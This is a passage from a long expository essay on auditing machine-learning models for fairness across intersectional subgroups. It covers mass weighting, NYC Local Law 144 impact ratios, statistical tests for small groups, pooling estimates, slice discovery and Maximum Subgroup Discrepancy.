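A fixed family of rules also removes some of the arbitrariness. Nobody has to choose between Black women and disabled women, because the family includes both. Kearns and colleagues also keep attributes that seem to make no difference, so in Kong's example disability would stay in the collection as long as the company recorded it. An attribute can have no average effect and still help decide who is accepted, as race and sex did among the 400 applicants. Kong's objection to statistical relevance therefore applies more to an auditor who selects attributes by their measured effects than to Kearns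 and colleagues.

But someone still has to choose which attributes to record and what values they can take. An extra attribute only slightly increases the amount of data an auditor needs, so there is little mathematical reason to leave one out. If a company leaves out disability, the reason is more likely to be cost, privacy or a belief that it doesn't matter. The airport scanner example still applies, because no rule can refer to a category missing from the data. Multicalibration can sometimes find such a group through other recorded details, but only if those details distinguish its members.

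An account of discrimination can also leave out a form of oppression, just as a database can lack a column, but it gives auditors reasons that they can state and others can dispute. Crenshaw's focus on race and sex was selective but not arbitrary, because she could point to court cases that Black women had lost.

### What subgroup measures leave out

Kong has two other objections that would apply even if everyone agreed on G. One is that subgroup measures focus on attributes when the problem is oppression. In *Gender Shades*, the programs' errors on darker-skinned women may have come from training photographs that showed mostly men and white people, from the biases of the workers who labelled them, or from a lack of diversity in the companies. Dividing people into finer groups can show which people the errors affect, but not what caused them.

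Kong also objects to parity itself. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and an algorithm admits a third of each group, ten white men and one Black woman. This satisfies statistical parity but leaves the field as white and male as before. Kong thinks a fair algorithm might have to admit two or all three of the Black women. Mirsch and colleagues point out that some Black women may not apply for jobs at all because they expect others to doubt their competence. An audit of selection rates misses these women because it counts only applicants.

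Mirsch and colleagues collect more criticisms of this kind, including that researchers tend to study disadvantage without examining the privileges of other groups, and that they often treat a decision as equally important to everyone it affects. A refused loan may be an inconvenience for one person and a disaster for another. Mirsch and colleagues therefore ask developers to study who holds power over a system and what it is for, and to accept that sometimes they should not deploy it.

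Vethman and colleagues ask whether AI suits the problem at all, which they call the "zero question". One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities unfairly accused 26,000 families of fraud. People with dual nationality were among those who suffered most. A model with equal false positive rates could have spread the accusations more evenly, but would not have given any family a better way to contest them.

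A better measure could address part of this critique. Baumann and colleagues propose comparing the average benefit or harm in each group, instead of the rate of decisions:

E(U | J = j, A = a)

U is the benefit or harm to a person, J is whatever gives people an equal claim to it, and A is the group. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 10% of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, and a refusal does one unit of harm in the first group and four in the second. The error rates are equal, but the average harm per creditworthy applicant is 0.1 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Baumann and colleagues also allow goals other than equality, such as choosing the model under which the worst-off group does best.

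Average outcomes cannot show who decided to build a system, whether people can appeal, or whether it should exist. Answering those questions requires other evidence, such as interviews and the history of an institution. Vethman and colleagues still see a use for subgroup measures, and credit *Gender Shades* with exposing racism and sexism in image recognition. They worry that organisations will treat good figures as proof of fairness. They took their recommendations from 63 research papers and discussed them with 27 workshop participants, who valued them but expected employers to resist some. The workshop did not test whether following the recommendations reduces harm.

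### How finely to divide people

After choosing an attribute such as race, an auditor still has to decide how many categories it should have. "Asian Pacific Islander" has a clear social meaning, because activists inspired by the Black civil rights movement adopted it in the late 1960s to unite several groups. But it covers Hmong, Cambodian, Japanese and Indian Americans, and a model may treat these groups very differently.

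Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested whether such groups should be merged or split. They trained a small neural network and five fairness algorithms on 2018 census data from California. Each algorithm was trained on the same people, with the Asian and Pacific Islander population labelled as one group, two groups or more than ten. They then measured the largest gap in true positive rates among the groups in the most detailed labelling, whichever labelling the algorithm had used.

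Training with the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap. In predicting travel time to work, the best result came from Kearns and colleagues' algorithm when it used only two groups, "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander", with a largest gap of 0.03. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit very small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being combined.

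Wang and colleagues found no general rule for the category "Other" either. In the 2000 census, 97% of the people who chose it as their race also said they were Hispanic, so the group is less mixed than its name suggests. They compared keeping the group separate, giving each member the race of the most similar person in the data, and ignoring the group in training. Keeping it separate often gave the most accurate predictions of employment, but for income, reassigning people worked better with two of the algorithms.

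Another experiment tested whether a model for Black women could learn from other people's data. Wang and colleagues trained the neural network on one group at a time, with the same number of people each time, and tested it on Black women. These figures are the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one:

| Prediction | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
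|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Public health coverage | 74% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Travel time | 67% | 63% | 64% | 59% |

For income, training on data from any group worked about equally well. For travel time, training on data from white men gave clearly worse predictions for Black women. A mixture of data from white women and Black men closed most of the gap for health coverage but apparently not for travel time, although those results were noisy.

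These were small models trained on data from one state, so the results do not show which groups a developer should merge today. Wang and colleagues' main recommendation, which does not depend on these results, is that developers can merge groups in training if experiments and knowledge of the setting support it, but should generally evaluate the model on the finest groups they have. Merging in training may help a small group by giving the model more data to learn from, but merging in an audit can only hide how the model treats that group. Wang and colleagues also warn against letting an algorithm reassign people without human oversight, because it might, for example, put a nonbinary person in a gender category they don't belong to.

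### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City law specifies which subgroups a bias audit of hiring software must compare. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the results are public.

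The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The auditor calculates these ratios for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and every combination of the two. The rule sets no minimum ratio.

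In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews and problems in handling complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department that enforces the law now has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

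Stricter enforcement would not help groups that the rule leaves out. An auditor does not have to examine age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, so a tool could reject every deaf applicant or every Black woman over fifty and the ratios would not show it. Employers must tell candidates how to request an accommodation for a disability, but the audit does not measure how the tool treats disabled people.

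The categories also merge people whom the tool may treat differently. The rule takes them from a federal employment report, and its sample tables divide sex into male and female only. The tables divide non-Hispanic applicants by race but put all Hispanic women in one row, so an auditor cannot see how the tool treats Black Latinas. "Asian" is a single category, despite the differences that Wang and colleagues were trying to capture. The ratios exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor only has to report the number of these applicants, which is 250 out of 2,821 in one of the rule's examples.

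Auditing one tool at a time also doesn't show what happens over a whole hiring process. Roy and colleagues call repeated discrimination at different stages "sequential discrimination". Suppose an employer uses three tools in a row, and each advances Black women at 0.9 times the rate of white men. Every tool passes the four-fifths rule, but Black women get through all three at 0.73 times the rate of white men.

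Some groups are in the tables but can still lose their ratio. If a category makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may exclude it from the calculation. These are some of the combinations in the rule's first example, which has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | May be excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 | No |
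| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 | No |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 | No |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 | Yes |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 | Yes |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 | Yes |

The lowest ratio is 0.979 for the sexes and 0.84 for races and ethnicities. Among combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below four-fifths. If the auditor excludes them, the lowest remaining ratio is 0.806, and the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule for every group. The auditor must justify the exclusion and publish the excluded group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a careful reader could still calculate the missing ratio.

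The exclusion is reasonable in that a ratio based on 17 people is unreliable. If the tool had selected one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90. But a category's share of the data is a poor guide to how much evidence there is about it. In the rule's second example, with 168 applicants, a category of four people makes up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must calculate its ratio. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people, even though that is enough to measure a selection rate to within about two percentage points.

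The same threshold could have excluded Black women at General Motors' St. Louis plant, the group whose case made intersectional discrimination famous. They made up 1.8% of the plant's workers near the end of 1973.

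## Judging small subgroups when data are scarce

When an auditor in New York leaves out a category of 17 people, the audit places no limit on how the tool treats them. Every approach to subgroup fairness encounters groups so small that a model may be doing them serious harm without anyone being able to tell from the data. Researchers disagree about what to do in such cases.

### Three requirements for a fairness measure

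Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any measure of fairness that covers small groups. One, which they call minimal justice, is that a measure should not hold a model to a lower standard for some groups, particularly those that have suffered discrimination, than for others. This requirement is weak because it gives disadvantaged groups only the same weight as everyone else.

Another requirement is consistent conceptualisation, which means that a measure should express the same idea of fairness throughout. If that idea is equality, the measure should require it for everyone. Himmelreich and colleagues say that Molina and Loiseau's definition fails this requirement because it allows a small share of people to face a severe disparity.

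The last is incentive compatibility, which means that a developer should not be able to improve a model's fairness score by collecting less data about a group or by making predictions the developer knows are wrong. Statistical parity fails the second requirement. Suppose 60% of the applicants in one group and 40% in another will repay a loan, and the bank knows exactly who they are. If it lends only to them, it violates statistical parity, and it can comply only by refusing applicants who will repay or lending to applicants who won't. Foulds and colleagues could answer that the repayment rates may themselves result from injustice.

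### What mass weighting allows

Under Kearns and colleagues' weighting by group size, a tolerance of 0.01 leaves any group with less than 1% of the population unprotected. In practice the cut-off is often higher. If a model accepts half of all applicants, no group's acceptance rate can be more than 50 percentage points from the average, so any group below 2% is unprotected. The requirement fails minimal justice because a model that chose half of General Motors' St. Louis workers for dismissal could have picked every Black woman in the plant without violating it.

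Mass weighting is more consistent than it may seem, because it sets the same limit for every group on the number of extra acceptances or refusals, compared with the overall rate. That number is the weighted gap times the size of the population. Among 100,000 applicants, a tolerance of 0.01 permits 1,000 extra refusals in any group, whether the group has 1,500 members or 50,000. This is a coherent limit on total harm, but it doesn't ensure equality, since the extra refusals could affect two-thirds of the smaller group.

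Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that mass weighting discourages data collection. In their example, a model is right about 15% of a group and 85% of people overall, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more records on the group, raising its share to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (The paper misprints this as 0.014.) With any tolerance between these two figures, the developer passes before collecting the data and fails afterwards, although the model treats nobody differently. The example holds overall accuracy fixed, but it would really fall to about 0.72 as the group's share grew. The second figure would then be 0.11, and the argument would still hold.

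Researchers tested the effect on 11 public datasets that contain small groups, adding a small group's records in steps and retraining the model each time. In the four datasets they describe in detail, the weighted gap rose for every small group in two and for nearly all in the other two, at least at first. When they enlarged the whole dataset and kept its proportions, the gap stayed about the same or fell.

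Reweighting is a good reply to this part of the case. Kearns and colleagues define a group's mass as the probability that a person drawn from the population belongs to it, so collecting more records does not change it. Survey researchers routinely correct for oversampling. Pew Research Center, for example, oversamples small groups in its polls and then weights them back to their actual share. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) uses the same correction in audits. In the example, the auditor would count each of the group's records as a twentieth of a record, so the mass would return to 0.01 and the weighted gap to 0.007.

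The experiments therefore tested a careless way of calculating a group's mass, which assumes that the group's share of the dataset is its true share. An auditor can avoid this error only by knowing the true share from a source the developer does not control.

The reply does not answer the minimal justice objection and, if anything, makes it clearer. Even if an auditor had 50,000 records proving a 60-point gap for a group with 1% of the population, the group's weighted gap would be only 0.006. Kearns and colleagues introduced the weighting partly because small groups are hard to measure, but it still applies once they have been measured.

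### The optimist and the pessimist

Himmelreich and colleagues' own proposal drops equality and asks whether a model works well enough for everyone. The auditor sets a floor, c, for a measure such as accuracy, and calculates a range for each group:

m ± 1.64 × √( m(1 − m) / n )

Here m is the measured accuracy in the group and n is the number of people. If the true accuracy were at one end of this range, there would be about a 5% chance of measuring a result at least as far from it as m is.

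An optimist presumes that the model reaches the floor for every group, and gives this up only if the upper end of some group's range is below c. A pessimist presumes that the model falls short for at least one group, and accepts it only if the lower end is above c for every group. With a floor of 0.7, the results are these:

| People in the group | Optimist rejects the model if accuracy is below | Pessimist needs accuracy above |
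|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

In a group of 50 people, the optimist accepts up to 20 mistakes by the model, while the pessimist accepts at most 10. An accuracy between the values in the two columns does not settle the question.

The choice of test also determines which groups matter. Each test can score a model by the highest floor the model would pass. For a model trained on the Adult census data, the optimist's score was 0.812, set by 4,256 white men in their fifties. The pessimist's score was 0.690, set by ten men in their sixties whose race was recorded as "other". The model was right for about 80% of the first group and 87% of the second, so the pessimist's score was lower only because the second group was so small.

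Himmelreich and colleagues argue that both tests satisfy minimal justice, since the floor is the same for every group and a group's share of the population doesn't matter. This slightly overstates the case for the optimist's test, which in effect allows lower accuracy in smaller groups. But it allows much less than mass weighting does. When a group is 20 times smaller, mass weighting permits a gap 20 times as large, while the optimist's margin below the floor grows less than fivefold. The optimist's margin also shrinks towards zero as the number of records grows.

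The pessimist needs every group to pass, which is difficult when there are many groups. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.8 in each of the 2,592 European combinations from Himmelreich and colleagues' example. With about 100 people, a single group has an 80% chance of passing an accuracy floor of 0.7. For an 80% chance that all the groups pass, the auditor needs roughly 470 people in each, or 1.2 million people with known outcomes in total, which few audits could ever collect.

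The formula for the range also breaks down in the smallest groups. If a model is right about all five members of a group, m(1 − m) is zero, so the lower end of the range is 1.0 and the pessimist accepts the model based on only five people. Even if the model made no mistakes, an exact calculation would require at least nine people to support a floor of 0.7.

A floor also permits large inequalities above it. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's 2017 program correctly classified 79% of darker-skinned women and all the lighter-skinned men. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, which puts the lower end of the range for their accuracy at 75%, so the program would have passed the pessimist's test with a floor of 70%. With the same floor, the programs from Face++ and IBM, at about 65%, would have failed the pessimist's test but narrowly passed the optimist's. All three programs would have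 failed both tests with a floor of 90%. The choice of floor therefore matters at least as much as the burden of proof, and statistics can't determine where to set it.

### Whether the tests reward ignorance

The optimist's test also creates a bad incentive, as Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer can benefit from collecting less data. If a model is right about 60% of a group, the upper end of the range is 71% with 50 people and 63% with 1,000. A developer who has to reach 70% passes with the small sample and fails with the large one. The pessimist's test rewards collecting more data, which narrows the range and raises its lower end.

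To see whether this matters in practice, they trained models on 18 public datasets. They identified the group that set each score, then retrained the models with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of that group's records. The optimist's score mostly rose with more records, as did accuracy and the pessimist's score. They conclude that the optimist's test did not discourage data collection, at least on these datasets.

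The experiment covers only the favourable case, in which the developer uses the new records to improve the model. A developer who collects them only to audit a finished model gets no such improvement and still has the problem in the example. The researchers also measured accuracy partly on people whose records the models had trained on, so memorisation may explain some of the rise.

### How often the data run out

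Two clinical studies from 2026 give an idea of how common the problem is. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, used records of intensive-care patients to compare two models that predict death in hospital, a random forest and a logistic regression. The study asked in which subgroups one model ranked patients by risk much better than the other. The test set had 50,650 patients, and Adu Bonsu fixed the list of subgroups in advance, requiring at least 50 training patients for each two-way combination. These are the shares of subgroups with enough data for adequate statistical power:

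| Subgroups defined by | Adequate power |
|---|---|
| One attribute | 75.0% |
| Two attributes | 31.3% |
| Three attributes | 0.0% |

Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score on the study's index, which combines the disagreement between the models with the death rate. There were 581 of them, too few for adequate statistical power. A group of 4,106 patients under 40 with no other recorded illnesses also lacked power, probably because few of them died, and power for measures like this one depends more on the number of deaths than on the number of patients.

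These percentages concern disagreement between two models within a subgroup, so they do not apply directly to gaps between subgroups, but they are still discouraging for a dataset of this size. Significant results in the smallest groups are also hard to trust. In simulations with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, Adu Bonsu's procedure detected a difference 60.6% of the time.

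*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used artificial patient records for 16 diseases, so that the researchers knew where the disparities came from. They measured the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rates. The gaps were largest for combinations of attributes, averaging 0.70 for race and insurance together, compared with 0.54 for neighbourhood deprivation, the single attribute with the largest average gap. But the smallest cells in these combinations had 30 to 45 patients, and the researchers left them untested because they had not set a minimum cell size in advance.

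Chance probably accounts for part of that pattern. The smallest subgroup defined by race and insurance had about three patients with the disease on average, so its true positive rate was mostly limited to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Race and insurance also define 14 subgroups, and the largest gap among 14 noisy rates will usually be big even if the underlying rates are similar.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan recommend reporting the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that a test would have an 80% chance of finding. They estimate it as

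2.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n⁺ )

where n⁺ is the number of people with a positive true label in the smallest cell, and p is a typical rate, here 0.3. For race and insurance it comes to 1.02, and no gap can exceed 1. For age it is 0.33. The measured gap for age was 0.11 and was not significant for any disease, which is no evidence that the model treats age groups alike. The estimate is rough, because it considers only the smallest cell. Deprivation had a gap below its supposed minimum of 0.67 and was still significant for all 16 diseases.

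### Collecting more data

An auditor can efficiently collect more data on small groups by sampling each group separately. Suppose four groups make up 40%, 40%, 19% and 1% of the population, and the auditor can collect 1,000 records. A random sample will include about ten people from the smallest group, while sampling the four groups equally will include 250. If acceptance rates are near 50%, the standard error for the smallest group falls from 16 percentage points to 3. The standard error for the whole population rises only slightly, from 1.6 points to 1.9.

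*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) explains how to calculate the sample size an audit needs, given the largest gap between groups that the auditor will tolerate. For example, if the tolerance is 5 points and the true gap is 15, the auditor needs about 310 people from each group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

Sometimes there are too few people in a subgroup to collect more data from. A hospital may treat only a few Native American women over 80 in a year, and waiting a decade for more data wouldn't help its current patients. Collecting sensitive data also costs money and intrudes on privacy, and Himmelreich and colleagues say they are not arguing for more collection in every case. Language models are easier to test, since an auditor can write as many test cases as needed, as Rahul and colleagues did when they changed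 only the caste and class labels in a description. Such tests can show how a label changes a model's output, but not how accurate the model is about real people.

### Pooling related groups

An auditor who can't get more data on a small group can use data from similar groups. Foulds and colleagues' hierarchical model does this. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does it by fitting a single regression to the measured rates of all the groups. The regression includes a term for every combination of attributes, so it can reproduce a group's own measured rate if the data support it.

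The basic calculation is a weighted average:

estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the measured rate, and τ is how far groups typically depart from what their separate attributes predict. Suppose a model accepts two of ten people in a group, the attributes predict 40%, and τ is 5 points. Then w is about 0.09 and the estimate is 38%. If the model accepted 200 of 1,000 people instead, w would be 0.91 and the estimate 22%.

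Pooling is usually reasonable because attributes considered separately explain most of the inequality between groups, at least in health research. But if the model accepts only 20% of the small group, a pooled estimate of 38% hides nearly all the harm. An auditor who pools should therefore also publish the group's measured rate, and should not use the pooled estimate to declare a group safe.

### Reporting a group as unresolved

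*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes a real audit that left a group unresolved. Anterior sells software that helps US health insurers decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. The researchers compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and chose 5 percentage points as the largest acceptable difference in error rates.

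For sex, age and a proxy for income, the whole confidence interval fell inside that limit, and the audit had enough cases to detect a 5-point difference. Only 920 records included race. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, but the audit had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. After adjustment for the medical guideline and sex, the interval for the difference was −4.7 to 5.5 points. Selvaraj and colleagues called the result for race inconclusive, although they could have claimed a pass because the unadjusted interval was just inside the limit.

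This is a company's audit of its own product. It merged all non-white patients into one group and did not test any combination of attributes, so it leaves more questions unanswered than the word "inconclusive" suggests.

Separate evidence suggests that forcing a verdict in such cases is a mistake. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran models with different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and checked whether they still passed a fairness limit of 0.05. The verdict changed in six of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the limit, and in none of the other 43. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and most of the contrast came from one set of models, but the pattern fits what sampling theory predicts.

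An auditor who calls a group unresolved must still decide whether the developer may use the model. Allowing its use amounts to following the optimist's rule, and blocking it the pessimist's. The decision should depend on how much harm the model's mistakes could do. Many mistakes by Anterior's software cause a delay that someone can put right, because the software can only recommend approval or a human review. If a model fails to warn of sepsis, a patient can die within hours, so the pessimist's rule is easier to defend in that case.

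### Rules that need no significance test

A regulator can also set limits that apply whatever the sample size. The four-fifths rule works this way if the regulator applies it to the measured rates alone. It protects small groups but causes many false alarms. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants, a group of ten has a 17% chance of falling below four-fifths of the average rate by luck.

Other rules do not use rates. Adu Bonsu suggests that a hospital could restrict a model's use for a group until there is more evidence, which makes sense if the group would then get competent human care. When harm is suspected in a group too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how a protected attribute could affect the result, and what the organisation has done in the past. For example, General Motors had hired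 hardly any Black women before 1970, so it was clear without a significance test that its last-hired, first-fired rule would put Black women among the first to be laid off.

### What each view would accept

Kearns and colleagues' approach does not need to determine whether a tiny group is treated fairly. The group's members get protection through the larger groups they belong to, such as all women or everyone over sixty. The same is true of multicalibration for groups below its minimum size, which a designer with more data can lower. Neither approach gives any assurance about harm confined to the tiny group.

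Foulds and colleagues would accept pooling, which they helped to develop, but would not exempt small groups. They would treat a wide range of plausible values as a reason to keep investigating. Cherian and Candès would withhold both the flag and the certificate. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they are closer to the pessimist when a developer claims that a model is fair.

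Rahul and colleagues face the greatest shortage of data because detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting an ordinary gap. Pooling helps them little because it starts from the additive prediction they want to test. They would do better with controlled comparisons like the one on caste and class.

People who choose groups for their social or legal meaning have the least reason to wait for a statistically significant result. Vethman and colleagues already ask developers to work with the people affected. Documented discrimination against Hungarian Roma looking for housing is a reason to examine a rental model closely, even if the test data include only six Roma. On this view, a developer who can't show that the model treats Roma acceptably may have to leave it unused.

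## Choosing which subgroups an audit should return

An audit can also return a subgroup that has plenty of data but nobody can describe, such as the people who satisfy the 18-term formula that Němeček and colleagues found. Whether this matters depends on what the subgroup is for. A developer may want to use it to correct the model, an engineer to learn why the model fails, and a regulator to hold someone responsible. Proponents of the main views on subgroup fairness disagree partly because they have different purposes in mind. Multicalibration is mainly a method of correction, while people who limit audits to socially salient groups are mostly concerned with responsibility.

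### Correcting a model

A computer can correct a model's scores for any subgroup whose members it can identify, even if the subgroup has no name. MCGrad does this at Meta for regions of the data that nobody has described. But some subgroups are much more useful for correction than others, and the more useful ones are not always those with the visible disparity.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays more accurately in one sex than in the other. Balancing the data between men and women did not help. Later work found that men's and women's X-rays differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model had learned to treat as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

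Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four data sets of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading object was a pacemaker. They selected the training images so that the pacemaker predicted the right answer for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, or 87.5% overall. In the test data, the pacemaker predicted no better than chance. They then applied four standard methods for reducing bias, each with many ways of dividing the training data into subgroups.

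Using the two groups that showed the disparity, such as the sexes, made overall performance worse than no correction in 10 of 16 experiments. These are the average results for the two methods that reweight the training data:

| Subgroups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups with the disparity | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
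| Misleading attribute and right answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three combined | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The gaps varied a lot between runs, but the pattern in accuracy was clear. In the X-ray setting, dividing the images by pacemaker and disease alone raised accuracy for the worse-off sex far more than dividing them by sex did.

This is because reweighting changes the balance between subgroups but not within them. The training data already had equal numbers of each sex, so balancing by sex changed nothing, and a pacemaker still predicted the right answer 87.5% of the time. Dividing the images by pacemaker and disease gives four subgroups. Two follow the misleading pattern, with 43.75% of the images each, and two contradict it, with 6.25% each. Weighting all four equally quadruples the influence of the images that contradict the pattern, so a pacemaker no longer predicts disease. Dividing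 by sex as well helps further because 80% of the contradicting images come from one sex.

This explains why dividing by sex did not help, but not why it did harm. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the correction methods perform slightly worse than ordinary training when the subgroups are irrelevant. Completely random subgroups usually did harm too.

Alloula and colleagues tested only one source of bias, which they had planted themselves. A developer usually doesn't know what causes a disparity and may have no record of which images show a pacemaker. Alloula and colleagues therefore advise developers to investigate a disparity before trying to correct it, but they still recommend measuring the result on the groups that people care about. Aslam and colleagues build this measurement into their auditing method, which uses the same subgroup definitions before and after a correction so that any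 new disparity is visible.

Correction therefore requires subgroups related to the cause of the errors, but these subgroups need not have any social meaning. For example, giving more weight to X-rays of patients who have a pacemaker and no fluid around their lungs can reduce a disparity between men and women.

### Explaining a failure

If a car's software misses stop signs in snow, its developers can collect more photographs of snowy roads, but only after someone notices that the errors occur in snow. Photographs are rarely labeled with attributes such as weather, so slice discovery algorithms group similar images on which a model makes many errors. A person then looks at each group, called a slice, and describes what its images have in common.

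*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the resulting descriptions are correct. The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects, including skis, giraffes and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices of photographs in which the model often missed the object. For comparison, the researchers made 20 slices of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each described 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. Three students described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

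The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 descriptions:

| Source of the slice | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
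| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. For the two algorithms, descriptions that fitted more of the slice were no more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06). Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' slices. About 85 descriptions are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the study does show that a coherent slice is poor evidence that a description is right.

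Suppose a model misses the skis in 30% of photographs, whether or not there is snow. An algorithm that looks for similar errors may return 20 snowy photographs in which the model missed the skis. People who see them will suspect that snow is the cause, and the description will fit all 20, but the slice leaves out the snowy photographs in which the model found the skis. Johnson and colleagues think something similar explains their result, because the algorithms are designed to select errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, and proposes testing each one on all the examples that fit it.

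The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

Slice discovery tools have changed since 2023, but some newer evidence does not address whether people describe the failures correctly. In a user study for *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion, but the study did not check their conclusions. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark with slices labelled by experts, which allows a more objective comparison of algorithms. It also concludes that people probably need to work more closely with the algorithms to discover slices, partly because a data set may contain few examples of some failures.

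### Searching only describable subgroups

If the data is a table of people's attributes, an auditor can avoid misleading slices by searching over descriptions instead of clusters. A description such as "female and over forty" covers everyone who fits it, including the people for whom the model works well.

The simplest descriptions are conjunctions of a few attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow 59,048 conjunctions, but only 200 use one or two attributes. A minimum size removes subgroups with too little data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), which concerns models that can decline to make a decision, searches for harmed subgroups separately within each sex, each race and each combination of the two, so that the minimum size doesn't favour subgroups of the largest populations. The method keeps only rules with a p-value below 0.01.

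The list will still contain near-duplicates, because a disparity in one subgroup also shows up in others that share its members. An auditor can remove the members of one subgroup from the data and check whether the others still show a gap, or skip any subgroup that shares most of its members with one already on the list.

Finally, the auditor should test the remaining subgroups on new data. A short list makes real disparities easier to detect, because a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.01 when testing five subgroups but below 0.00000085 when testing all 59,048.

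### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, propose a measure that returns the single conjunction most unequally represented in two populations:

MSD = the largest value, over all conjunctions S, of |μ(S) − ν(S)|

Here μ(S) and ν(S) are the shares of the two populations that belong to S. An auditor can compare the people a model accepts with those it rejects, and a developer can compare training data with a census to check whether the data are representative. Among the 400 applicants in the earlier example, the discrepancy is 0.5 for Black men and zero for each race or sex alone.

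The main advantage over older distances between populations is that MSD needs less data. With d yes-or-no attributes and at least N people from each population, the true value is, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

measured MSD + 4 × √( (2d + log(2/δ)) / 2N )

As in Kearns and colleagues' bound, the data needed for a given precision grow only in proportion to the number of attributes. With 20 attributes, 10,000 people from each population and 95% confidence, the allowance for error is about 0.19. That is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1, but estimates in practice are usually much closer to the true value.

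Total variation, a common alternative to MSD, adds up the differences across every complete combination of attributes. With 20 attributes there are 1,048,576 combinations. If a population were spread evenly over them and we drew two random samples of 10,000 people from it, few people in one sample would share a combination with anyone in the other. The measured total variation between the samples would be about 0.99, even though they came from the same population. Their MSD would rarely exceed 0.05.

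The researchers use mixed-integer optimisation to find the conjunction. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each attribute value, indicating whether the description includes that value. Constraints make a person a member of the subgroup exactly when every chosen value applies to them, and require at least ten members. The solver then searches for the set of values with the largest discrepancy.

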